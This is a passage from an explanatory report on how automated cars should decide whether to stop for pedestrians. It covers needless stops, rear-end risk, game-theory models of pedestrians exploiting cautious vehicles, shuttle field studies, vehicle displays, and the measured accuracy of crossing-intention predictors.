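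Rough arithmetic shows how both long blockages and brief needless stops could matter. If cars arrive every 6 s and cannot get past, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes causes about 12.6 vehicle-hours of delay, as much as some 1,900 needless stops of 4 s. If a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis made ten of these short stops per car per day, a figure invented for this example, they would cause about 68 vehicle-hours of delay a day, more than five such blockages, and no one would report any of them as an incident.

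### Collisions from behind

The danger to the driver behind depends heavily on how late the automated car starts to brake. In another illustrative case, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the follower is 1 s (14 m) behind and can brake at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the driver behind has about 3.1 s to react and avoid a collision. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the driver has only 1 s, which someone glancing at a phone will easily exceed. A planner that delays stopping for an undecided pedestrian until it must brake hard is therefore much more likely to cause a rear-end collision than one that brakes early and gently, even if both stops are needless.

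Evidence from the road does not separate these collisions from others. One entry that Tandon and colleagues took from a 2024 report on a Californian hearing mentions driverless cars whose sudden stops caused accidents, but gives no number. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. It also gives Waymo's estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities.

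The low total across the fleet is reassuring because it makes it unlikely that needless stops are causing injuries on a large scale. But the stops could still be causing more collisions from behind, with the increase hidden by a large reduction in other crashes. Attributing a crash to the human driver doesn't rule this out. The driver who runs into a stationary car is usually at fault, but the crash might not have happened if the car had kept going.

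The queue may also endanger pedestrians. Morris and Craig concluded in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* that developers should aim for speeds closer to the surrounding traffic and for smaller queues to protect pedestrians near automated vehicles. One plausible mechanism is overtaking, because an impatient driver who pulls out around a car stopped at a crossing cannot see whether somebody is walking in front of it.

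### Whose delay counts

Measuring delay only in vehicle-seconds leaves out pedestrians, who can account for most of the added waiting. Poudel and colleagues criticise traffic-signal research for concentrating on vehicles. In the corridor they studied, there were 11 pedestrians for every vehicle at the observed demand. Each pedestrian waited 3.8 s longer with fixed signals than when drivers yielded. This added about 2.3 hours of pedestrian waiting per hour of operation, compared with about 0.6 hours for vehicles.

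A cautious stopping rule delays traffic, but it also saves time for some pedestrians who would otherwise have waited at the kerb while cars went by. That time should be counted against the delay. How much weight it gets is partly a political choice. Counting people instead of vehicles favours pedestrians on a campus, but it favours traffic when a bus with 40 passengers is in the queue.

Some planners would also welcome slower cars for their own sake. Hegde and colleagues write that American street design has for decades centred on vehicles at the expense of other road users, and they call this approach outdated. They tested several layouts for a stretch of Belmont Avenue in Chicago, and those with more vehicle lanes carried more traffic but had more severe conflicts between road users. They let planners trade throughput against safety by setting a weight α between 0 and 1, and don't claim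 that any one value is right. The AFiM results also support slowing cars, since the 40 km/h cap reduced capacity very little.

These are good arguments for yielding and for low speeds, but they support needless stops only weakly. A needless stop doesn't get any pedestrian across sooner, though the rule that causes it helps other pedestrians by preventing missed yields. Scattered stops also don't calm traffic well, because a car that stops for a bystander returns to 50 km/h between crossings. A 30 km/h limit lowers its speed along the whole street. Over 500 m, the lower limit delays each driver by 24 s, twice as long as one needless stop, but it doesn't create a queue. It also lets the car get closer to the crossing before it has to decide whether to stop.

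The interests of pedestrians and drivers don't always conflict. When demand in the corridor was doubled, adaptive signals gave both groups a shorter average wait than yielding without signals.

### What would show a net loss

Delay alone is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of a cautious rule that prevents serious injuries. In the invented example of the enlarged zone, a developer accepted 19 needless stops for each missed yield prevented. At 79 vehicle-seconds each, those stops add about 25 vehicle-minutes of delay, which costs roughly $8 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier, with one person per car. At the official value of a statistical life used earlier, the zone would be worth its delay if more than about one in 1.4 million of the missed yields it prevented would have been fatal. Even with 99 needless stops for each missed yield prevented, the threshold is only about one in 270,000.

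Injuries could change the balance much more quickly. With the figures invented earlier, the enlarged zone would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than one needless stop in 57,000 were fatal. An operator that recorded 171,000 needless stops and no resulting deaths could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 57,000. The invented fleet, with 10,000 needless stops a day, would make that many in under three weeks. Measuring how many deaths the rule prevents is harder, because fatal missed yields are rare and their real frequency is unknown.

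The most convincing evidence would come from a trial in which an operator gave a stricter stopping rule to a random half of its cars and ran both halves on the same streets. The trial would have to record full stops for people who then did not cross, the delay to everyone behind, the time pedestrians spent waiting, missed yields, and collisions and near misses both in front of the car and behind it. It would need to last long enough to show whether pedestrians changed their behaviour in response. The stricter rule would be a net loss if it caused more injuries in total, or if it prevented too few to justify the time everyone on the street lost.

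The case for a rule that causes many needless stops also depends on the alternative. Such a rule may well be better than one that lets the car drive past people waiting to cross. But if another rule prevents just as many missed yields with fewer stops for bystanders, the extra stops are a loss, even if people value their time very little.

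## Pedestrians who learn that the vehicle will yield

If pedestrians learn that automated cars stop for anyone near the road, some may start walking out where they would have waited for a human driver. The car must then stop to avoid hitting them. This stop is necessary, but the car's reputation for caution helped cause it. Some authors who write about freezing robots mean this problem rather than the one in dense crowds.

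### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a car heading for the same spot are in a milder version of this game. The table shows how many seconds each loses. The numbers are invented, and 1,000 s stands for a collision.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 2 s, car 2 s | Pedestrian 5 s, car 0 s |
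| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0 s, car 5 s | Pedestrian 1,000 s, car 1,000 s |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, but the pedestrian has to choose without knowing what the car will do. If *q* is the probability that the car keeps going, stepping out costs less on average when

$$1000\,q < 5\,q + 2\,(1-q)$$

This holds when *q* is below about 0.2%. If the car always yields, *q* is zero and only the middle column of the table applies. The pedestrian then loses 2 s by waiting and nothing by stepping out, so stepping out is the best reply. The pedestrian only has to know how the car behaves, and need not be hostile or reckless. Each such pedestrian delays the car by 5 s, so 20 in a row would delay it by 100 s.

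Pedestrians often wait for human drivers to pass. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1998 Swedish study in which drivers gave way in only 5% of the situations where a pedestrian was present at a zebra crossing.

### Millard-Ball's forecast

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball used the game of chicken to forecast how self-driving cars could change cities. He argues that pedestrians on most streets now give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is distracted or drunk. Self-driving cars would remove that doubt, so people could cross in front of them with impunity as long as the cars had enough distance to brake. Pedestrians may only have to step into the street to make a car slow down, and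 cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as saying that, for the passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old ...".

Millard-Ball describes three ways in which cities and travellers could respond, which Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* sets out:

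- Pedestrians take over the centre. Cars drop their passengers at the edge of busy districts, and planners redesign the streets for walking.
- Authorities protect the speed of traffic. They remove crosswalks, put fences between pavement and road, and fine more jaywalkers. Pedestrians also bear most of the liability for collisions.
- Travellers go back to driving themselves, because a human driver can still win at chicken.

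He does not predict which of these will prevail. According to TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets says study*, he suggests that cities wanting more walkable streets could use shared-space designs such as the Dutch *woonerf*, where pedestrians may use the whole width of the street. On this view, pedestrians' new power over cars could benefit the neighbourhood even though it is a problem for passengers.

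The forecast holds only if pedestrians can recognise automated vehicles or human drivers have become rare. Millard-Ball concedes this, and later experiments suggest that road users often fail to recognise them. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe studies in which a hidden driver made a car look driverless. In one, only 18.7% of road users identified the car as automated. In another, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver's seat was empty, and 98% did after the experimenters prompted them. Robotaxis may be easier to recognise where they are common and have bulky sensors on their roofs.

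Taken literally, the game also makes exploitation harder to explain than the forecast suggests. At the official value of a statistical life used earlier, $11.6 million, and with time valued at $20 an hour, dying is equivalent to losing about 2 billion seconds. If every collision were fatal, the pedestrian in the table should step out only if the chance of the car failing to stop were below about one in a billion. No car is that reliable, so a pedestrian who calculated perfectly would wait even for a very cautious one. People often step out in front of human drivers, so they evidently don't calculate like this. Whether they exploit automated cars therefore depends on habit and on how safe crossing feels, which only observation can establish.

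A false sense of safety could endanger pedestrians who learn that automated cars always yield, because a car will still hit someone who steps out within its stopping distance. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, compares Millard-Ball's argument with one Peltzman made in 1975, that people can offset the benefit of a safety measure by behaving more riskily.

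### Sequential Chicken

The simple game has only one decision, but a real pedestrian and driver keep adjusting their speeds as they approach each other. Sequential Chicken, which Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, models the approach as a series of small games. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews the model and the experiments based on it.

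The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. The vehicle is *y* squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They crash if both are on square 0 or 1 at once. Each benefits from getting past the crossing point quickly but would lose much more from a crash than from slowing down. They can't swerve or stop completely, and they can communicate only through their speeds.

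The value *V* of a position is what each player can expect from it if both play as well as possible. Camara and Fox simplify the calculation so that it depends only on the two distances:

$$V(y,x) = \operatorname{Nash}\begin{pmatrix} V(y-1,\,x-1) & V(y-1,\,x-2) \\ V(y-2,\,x-1) & V(y-2,\,x-2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows show the vehicle's choice to go slow or fast, and the columns show the pedestrian's. Each entry is the value of the position that the two choices lead to. "Nash" stands for the expected result at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by changing alone. Since both players always move forward, every game ends in a crash or a safe passage, so the software can work backwards from those endings to the value of every earlier position.

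Suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian are both three squares away. If both go fast, they land on square 1 and crash. If both go slow, they land on square 2, and any choice on the next turn puts both in the crash area. They avoid a crash only if one goes fast and the other goes slow. Neither wants to lose time by going slow, so in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes slow with probability just under one half, and they crash about half the time.

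Players rarely get that far, because they can yield on earlier turns. The chance of yielding on a given turn is small when they are far apart and rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as one yields and the other doesn't, the conflict is over and both go fast. With invented chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over five turns, a player has a 15% chance of never yielding, and the chance that neither yields is about 2%. More turns would reduce this chance but never bring it to zero. The remaining risk gives a pedestrian a reason to let the vehicle go first, and a vehicle that always yields removes that risk.

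If a crash would harm one player less than the other, that player has an advantage in the game. Camara and Fox point out that this can make it rational to buy a heavy SUV, because other people will give way to it. This could lead to an arms race, which governments might discourage with taxes. It is also a reason not to use the model uncritically to control a car, since a strategy that is best for the players can favour a vehicle for being dangerous to pedestrians.

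### A test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of the model with a physical automated vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each in front of OpenPodcar2, a small one-passenger vehicle. They told the volunteers that the vehicle would change its speed like a human driver, either to let them pass or to try to pass first. Every half second, the software checked whether the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to reach the same point at about the same time. If so, it picked full or half speed at random, using the model's probabilities and a crash penalty of 100 s.

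The researchers recorded 572 such conflict states among 5,773 data points. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. In 26%, the pedestrian immediately slowed down. Hardly anyone had yielded at 4 m from the meeting point, but nearly everyone had by the time they were close to it. The model reproduced this S-shaped rise well. The fit was worse below about 1 m, where almost everyone still in conflict yielded but the model predicted that only about half would.

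The best-fitting crash cost was 3 s. In the table of the simple game, waiting loses the pedestrian 5 s, so with this crash cost stepping out would be the better choice even if the car kept going. People don't regard a real collision as less bad than a 5 s wait, and the conditions of the experiment explain much of the low value.

Soni and Fox capped the vehicle's speed at 0.2 m/s, about a seventieth of 50 km/h, so contact with it would probably have been harmless. They slowed the volunteers to match by having them put one foot in every floor tile, which cut their pace to less than a third of their usual walking speed. The volunteers also knew that a passenger would abort the crossing if they were in danger. The passenger could cut the power by releasing a switch, and did so three times. All three volunteers said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would otherwise have been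 less aggressive. Under the instructions, an aborted crossing counted as the pedestrian's "death", but the actual penalty was a failed attempt.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation. When Camara and Fox had pairs of people walk towards each other in a laboratory, the results also implied that people treated a collision as about as bad as losing 3 s. In virtual reality, where people could see a car hit them, they cared far more about avoiding a collision than saving time. People seem to behave differently when the danger looks convincing.

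The 57% figure is also weak evidence about ordinary streets, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the meeting point after each crossing that the pedestrian won, and further away after each loss. This produced plenty of conflicts but also pushed the results towards an even split. Soni and Fox never ran a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment can't show whether people would have learned to exploit one, or how much time the vehicle saved by sometimes refusing to yield. It does show that people at very low speed yield in roughly the pattern the model predicts.

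### What people did around automated shuttles

Shuttles in public places provide more direct evidence of exploitation. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a shuttle that ran for three days at an indoor trade fair, where its route passed a pedestrian crossing with signals. Pedestrians had a green signal 94.6% of the time, and it turned red only when the shuttle was near. Even so, they crossed against red 65 times in 208 shuttle crossings, or about 31%. Some of these incidents delayed the shuttle by more than 40 s, on a trip that averaged about two minutes.

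Ochs and colleagues attribute this to an expectation that automated vehicles will always yield. But they also observed that most of the people were knowingly testing the shuttle, which suggests they were more curious about whether it would stop than in the habit of relying on it. Visitors to a technology stand have time to spare and a reason to play with the exhibit. A safety driver was on board, and there was no human-driven shuttle for comparison. The observations do show that a red signal alone may not deter people when the vehicle looks harmless.

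Madigan and colleagues found much less of this on ordinary streets. They analysed about 23 hours of video from CityMobil2, a European project that ran slow automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Of the 516 interactions they could categorise, only five involved somebody testing the vehicle. A teenage girl stuck out her leg in front of it, two men separately jumped into its path, two boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and another man seemed to be communicating with its operator. People stopped 37 times to let the shuttle pass. In Trikala they did so more often than expected at zebra crossings, where they should have had priority.

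This study is only weak evidence that pedestrians learn to take advantage of vehicles that yield, though Soni and Fox cite it for that claim, as do Camara and Fox. The five cases may be an undercount, because somebody crossed in front of the shuttle in 186 other interactions, and a video can't show whether that person was counting on it to stop. But Madigan and colleagues concluded that people mostly kept to their existing habits. Many had probably met a shuttle only once or twice, so the study could not follow how their behaviour changed with experience.

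The 14 near misses in the videos suggest that not every close crossing is a challenge to the vehicle. One woman stood in the shuttle's lane with her back to it and jumped aside when she noticed it. Another, with a pram, took longer than the people around her to get out of the way. Several near misses happened at pedestrian crossings, where people apparently thought they had priority and the shuttle did not stop completely.

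Studies disagree about whether pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations when the vehicle was automated. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles. Neither result measures what people do on the street, because the survey recorded intentions and the second result comes from encounters that a learned model generated. Lee and Domeyer also report that studies tended to find a difference in behaviour when they told participants the vehicle was automated and often found none when they didn't, which could account for some of the disagreement.

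### Whether a vehicle may threaten people

In Sequential Chicken, a vehicle makes progress only because pedestrians believe it might hit them. Camara and Fox say that programming a vehicle to cause an occasional crash is clearly undesirable and unethical. They warn that a resulting death might be treated as premeditated killing rather than an accident, because the choice was deliberate. They add that engineering has almost no precedent for deliberately harming members of the public, even where others benefit.

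Camara and Fox reply that the deterrent doesn't have to be a collision. In the model, a rare and severe penalty can have the same effect as a frequent and mild one. For example, a one in 200,000 chance of losing a million seconds is an average loss of 5 s, and so is an even chance of losing 10 s. The mild penalty they prefer is the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. Edward Hall, who founded the study of personal space in the 1960s, put the outer edge of the intimate zone at 0.45 m, the personal zone at 1.2 m and the social zone at 3.6 m. Camara and Fox also mention horns, jets of water and screens that draw attention to people who block the vehicle, though these would raise legal problems.

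Whether closeness can replace collision depends on speed, as their own formulas show. If somebody in the vehicle's path is closer than its stopping distance, neither side can prevent a crash. Beyond a longer distance, the pedestrian can still get clear without any help from the vehicle:

$$d_{\text{escape}} = v\,t_p + w\,\frac{v}{v_p}$$

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *w* its width, *t_p* the pedestrian's reaction time and *v_p* their walking speed. Between the two distances, the pedestrian has to trust the vehicle to brake. According to Camara and Fox, this zone of trust matches Hall's social zone to within 4% when the vehicle moves at walking speed.

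These illustrative figures assume braking at up to 7 m/s², reaction times of 0.5 s for the vehicle and 1 s for the pedestrian, a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and a vehicle 1.8 m wide.

| Vehicle speed | Crash unavoidable within | Pedestrian must trust the vehicle to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.8 m | From 0.8 to 3.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | From 21 to 32 m |

A delivery robot at 5 km/h can come uncomfortably close to a pedestrian and still stop. A car at 50 km/h can't enter the personal space of somebody in its path without hitting them. It could frighten a pedestrian by braking late, from 25 m away, but that would leave only 4 m, or about 0.3 s, for error. This kind of intimidation therefore works for slow vehicles in pedestrian areas but not for cars at ordinary city speeds.

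Even a mild penalty can fall on the wrong people. Someone who walks onto a German zebra crossing because they trust the car to yield has a legal right to do so, and a car that tried to deter them would be at fault. The model also assumes that everyone knows the rules of the game and can respond. A blind person may not see the vehicle approaching, a child may not understand it, and the woman with the pram in La Rochelle could not move quickly. A developer who wanted to use discomfort as a deterrent would have to distinguish these people from someone deliberately blocking the road, and would probably need a much better reason than avoiding a few seconds' delay.

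### Braking as a signal

Many standoffs can be resolved without a threat, because neither side wants to exploit the other and they just don't know who will go first. Lee and Domeyer report that road users judge whether somebody will yield mainly from how they move. In the human-participant data used in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), for cars approaching at the same speed, people started to cross sooner when the car began braking earlier and stopped further from the crosswalk.

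A smooth approach can instead make pedestrians hesitate. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a vehicle turning left, nine of them with an automated vehicle. In several of the nine, the pedestrian slowed down as the vehicle entered the intersection, although the vehicle made no sudden movement. These pedestrians may have taken the lack of visible braking as a sign that it wouldn't yield. With so few cases, this explanation still needs to be tested.

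Clear, early braking can also save the car time. If the pedestrian understands it and crosses promptly, the car may be able to speed up again without stopping. But braking can also prompt people to cross who would have stayed on the pavement, as in Wongpiromsarn's example, where slowing down drew people into the road. A car that brakes gently for everyone near the kerb therefore misleads people it has no reason to yield to. Very small movements may not help either. Lee and Domeyer describe a driving-simulator study of overtaking in which brief decelerations had no effect on other drivers' decisions, perhaps because they were too small to notice.

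### Lights and displays on the vehicle

An automated car can't nod or wave, so many researchers have tried giving it lights, symbols or text to communicate with people outside. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2023) tested such signals in virtual reality. Fifty people crossed a four-lane road, away from any junction or marked crossing, to pick up food on the other side. The study covered 1,331 crossings.

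The cars kept their speed, up to 20 mph (32 km/h), if the pedestrian stayed at the kerb or hesitated near the edge of a lane. They yielded once the pedestrian walked into the strip of road in front of them. In one condition, the cars had no lights. In another, they behaved identically but showed a yellow light, which participants had learned meant that the car was negotiating, and a red one when it was too close to stop. In a third, the researchers added groups of cars that showed a blue light and never yielded.

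| Change in average time | Waiting at the kerb | Waiting in the middle | Whole crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light compared with no light | 1.77 s shorter | 1.58 s shorter | 3.28 s shorter |
| Blue groups added, compared with yellow alone | 2.08 s longer | 1.91 s longer | 3.79 s longer |

The yellow light saved pedestrians time although the cars drove no differently, so better information was probably enough to help people decide faster. Adding groups of cars that showed a blue light and did not yield cancelled the gain, and pedestrians' times did not differ significantly from those without lights. People evidently waited for the blue groups to pass. The experiment can't separate the effect of the blue light from the effect of not yielding, because every group that did not yield showed the light. Participants also had to learn the colours and pass a check before they started, which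 a city could not require of every pedestrian. Zou and colleagues report pedestrians' times but not vehicles' delays, so the study doesn't show whether the blue groups helped traffic.

A display can also mislead pedestrians. In a virtual-reality study that Lee and Domeyer describe, participants crossed earliest and had the highest trust when a display showed that the vehicle was yielding. When the researchers paired that display with a vehicle that did not yield, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely, compared with none when the vehicle had no display or one that showed only that it was automated. Three people are too few to estimate the risk, but it is plausible because people who trust a signal have less reason to watch the car itself.

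Two documents from the standards body ISO give guidance on such displays, the more recent from 2025. A display should match the vehicle's movement, should not advise people what to do, and should use no more than three messages. Advice such as "walk" could be dangerous at a crossing with several lanes, because a car in the next lane may not stop. The documents leave open whether vehicles need displays at all, and Lee and Domeyer consider that question unresolved after a decade of research.

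Most such experiments involve one vehicle and one pedestrian. *PedSUMO* (Colley, Czymmeck and colleagues, 2024) extends a widely used traffic simulator to study whole cities. The program finds pedestrians who are waiting for an automated vehicle to pass at a crossing where they don't have priority. To calculate the probability that each one crosses anyway, it multiplies a base rate by factors such as waiting time, street width, vehicle size and whether the vehicle has a display.

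The researchers simulated four cities, with 125 combinations of the share of automated vehicles, the share with displays and the base rate of defiance. In Ingolstadt, Germany, the only city whose results the paper presents, collisions fell as the share of automated vehicles rose. So pedestrians who take advantage of cautious vehicles need not cause more collisions overall. But the base rate of defiance is an input to the simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the other numbers are educated guesses. The simulation can show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, but can't predict whether they will learn to do so. The paper also gives no figures for traffic delay.

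### Signals at the crossing and fines

A traffic light shows everyone who has priority, so nobody has to interpret a particular car's behavior. At the trade fair, the signal could either clear the shuttle's path or make it wait, and trips were shorter when the shuttle had priority. The signal also displayed a countdown to the next change. It stayed green for pedestrians until a shuttle approached, so it barely delayed them.

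But a red light doesn't change what happens if a pedestrian steps out and the car yields. In the table of the simple game, the pedestrian would still lose nothing by stepping out and 2 s by waiting. Respect for the rule may be enough to make many people wait, and a fine can give the rest a reason to wait that doesn't depend on the risk of being hit. For example, if time is valued at $20 an hour, a $50 fine is equivalent to 9,000 s, so a chance of more than one in 4,500 of having to pay it would outweigh the 2 s.

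Measures to keep pedestrians from walking out in front of automated cars have drawbacks. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen in China has tried using face recognition to identify and fine jaywalkers, which means watching everyone who crosses. Putting a signal everywhere people want to cross would be expensive, and fences would lengthen many walks. On a quiet street, these measures may well be worse than the occasional delays they would prevent.

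## Telling who intends to cross from who is only nearby

Developers can avoid many needless stops by basing the decision to stop on whether a person seems to intend to cross, judged from their movement and surroundings, rather than on where they are. Published predictors estimate this intention fairly well on recorded video, but their reported accuracy is a poor guide to how often a car would stop needlessly.

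### From cues to a probability

Pedestrians are more likely to cross if they are walking towards the kerb rather than along it, or facing the road rather than a shop window. The software in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) takes labels for such cues as input: whether the person is walking or standing, which way they are moving, whether they are looking at the car, and whether they nod or gesture. Its other inputs are the person's position in the camera image, the car's speed, and features of the road such as the number of lanes.

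The gap in traffic also matters, because someone who wants to cross may wait for a larger one. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reviews research in which people accept a gap more often when the approaching car will take longer to arrive, and accept shorter gaps after a long wait.

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) adds the distance and angle in the image from the pedestrian to the nearest piece of road, the pavement, two other pedestrians and two vehicles. It does not work out whether the other pedestrians are companions or strangers. On one dataset, removing these measurements lowered the share of crossers it caught only from 88% to 85%, so most of the useful information came from the other inputs.

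Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, use 16 video frames, which cover about half a second. For each frame, their software collects the person's appearance, pose and position, a map of the scene, estimates of depth, and the car's speed. A neural network combines all of this into a score *z* and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

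$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 converts to the number 0.5, and a score of 2 converts to 0.88. Training adjusts the network until people who start to cross 1 to 2 s later tend to get high numbers and everyone else tends to get low ones. The software predicts a crossing if the number is at least 0.5.

That number is not necessarily the real chance of a crossing. Most people in the training video don't cross, so Rahman and colleagues make errors on the rarer group count for more. If *n*₁ training examples show a crossing and *n*₀ do not, a perfectly trained network would inflate the true odds by the ratio of the two:

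$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{n_0}{n_1}$$

If 18% of the examples show a crossing, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real crossing probability of 18%. A developer who reads the output as a probability would therefore make the car stop for many more people than intended.

### Results on the standard datasets

Researchers mostly test these predictors on two video datasets filmed from cars, PIE and JAAD. According to *GLANCE-LT* (2026), PIE contains more than six hours of driving in Toronto with 1,842 annotated pedestrians, and JAAD contains 346 clips, each 5 to 10 s long, from North America and Europe. *ACIT* (2025) reports that one version of JAAD, JAAD-beh, has 495 people who cross and 191 who don't. The other version, JAAD-all, adds 2,100 visible people who don't cross.

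All the results in the table come from about half a second of video and concern a crossing that starts 1 to 2 s later. Recall *R* is the share of crossers that the software catches, and precision *P* is the share of the people it flags who do cross. The papers don't give the share of non-crossers that the software wrongly flags, *F*, but it follows from these two figures and the accuracy *A*:

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}, \qquad F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

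Here π is the share of crossers in the test. The published scores are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

| Dataset and predictor | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Non-crossers wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, Landry and Akhloufi | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 5% |
| PIE, Rahman and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 5% |
| JAAD-all, Landry and Akhloufi | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 9% |
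| JAAD-all, Rahman and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 6% |
| JAAD-all, Li and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 8% |
| JAAD-beh, Rahman and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 68% |
| JAAD-beh, Li and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 46% |

These are among the best published scores, although a comparison by Li and colleagues also lists a predictor with an accuracy of 0.94 on PIE.

The results for JAAD-beh are far worse than the rest. It leaves out the 2,100 people who were not doing anything related to crossing, so its remaining non-crossers are harder to tell apart from crossers. An accuracy of 0.74 is hardly better than the 0.72 that would come from predicting that everyone will cross. Today's predictors are therefore good at ruling out people who obviously aren't going to cross, but much weaker with people who look as if they might.

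Results on another dataset, PSI, support the same conclusion. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reports that its model caught 84% of crossing cases in the first version of PSI and wrongly predicted crossing in 6% of the others. In the more difficult second version, it caught 81% of crossing cases and wrongly predicted crossing in 39% of the others.

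The forecasts also come late for a car at 50 km/h, which has to start braking about 4 s before the crossing to stop comfortably. If the software recognises the intention to cross 1 to 2 s before the person steps out, the car can stop comfortably only if it is still 2 to 3 s away when they do. Landry and Akhloufi's software also takes about 0.2 s to compute a forecast on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to detect and track the person. The car covers nearly 3 m in that time.

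### Why scores on clips overstate performance on the road

Accuracy depends partly on the share of people in the video who cross. In the JAAD-all dataset, software that never predicted a crossing would be right about 82% of people but miss everyone who crossed. Precision also depends on this share, so neither figure carries over to a street where a different share of people cross.

The way researchers cut the clips also makes the task easier. They know when each person started to cross and choose video that ends 1 to 2 s earlier. For people who never cross, they count back from the last frame that shows the person. On the road, it isn't known in advance whether or when someone will cross, so a car has to keep judging the same person as it approaches. The clip scores don't measure the error rate over a whole approach. If a car judged a bystander ten times, with an independent 5% chance of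 a false alarm each time, it would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of cases. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive judgements are not independent and a planner can wait for several alarms in a row.

Including the car's own speed as an input also produces misleadingly good results. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) found that most crossings in PIE happened when the car was stationary or slow. A model given only this speed reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning it scored a random crosser higher than a random non-crosser 83% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise when the human driver was yielding. When Li and colleagues removed speed from their inputs, accuracy on PIE fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

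In an automated car, this cue would be circular, because the prediction would partly depend on the car's own decision. If the car slowed for any reason, the software would rate the pedestrian as more likely to cross, and the car would slow further. If the car kept its speed, the software would rate the pedestrian as more likely to wait.

Some inputs are also more accurate than a car could obtain. Li and colleagues used the datasets' annotations of gaze, gestures and movement. They expect sensors to supply this information in practice, but camera-based estimates of where a distant person is looking will sometimes be wrong, so a car probably can't yet match the recall of 0.99 on JAAD-all.

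Predictors also perform worse when the setting changes. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) trained predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, and warned that benchmark results don't always reflect robustness on the road. Landry and Akhloufi trained each model on PIE and JAAD-all combined, without the car's speed. Their own model caught 74% of crossers on PIE and 62% on JAAD-all. An older model caught every crosser on JAAD-all, but only 20% of the people it flagged were crossers. Since crossers made up about 20% of the test set, it was flagging almost everyone, much as the position rule does.

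### One hundred approaches

In the earlier example of 100 approaches, 30 people intend to cross and have priority. A hypothetical classifier that identifies 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 70 would stop the car 35 or 36 times, 7 of them needlessly, and miss 1 or 2 crossers. The position rule made 70 needless stops for the same 100 people.

Published error rates give worse results for the same 100 people. At Landry and Akhloufi's rates on JAAD-all, the car would stop needlessly for about 7 people and miss 5 or 6 crossers. At Rahman and colleagues' rates on JAAD-beh, it would stop needlessly for about 48 and miss 2 or 3 crossers.

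The next table shows how the trade-off changes with the threshold if the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group. The curves are placed so that the middle row matches the assumed classifier.

| Crossers caught | Others wrongly flagged | Stops | Needless stops | Missed crossers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 25 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 90% | 5% | 31 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 95% | 10% | 36 | 7 | 1.5 |
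| 99% | 27% | 49 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 57% | 70 | 40 | 0.03 |

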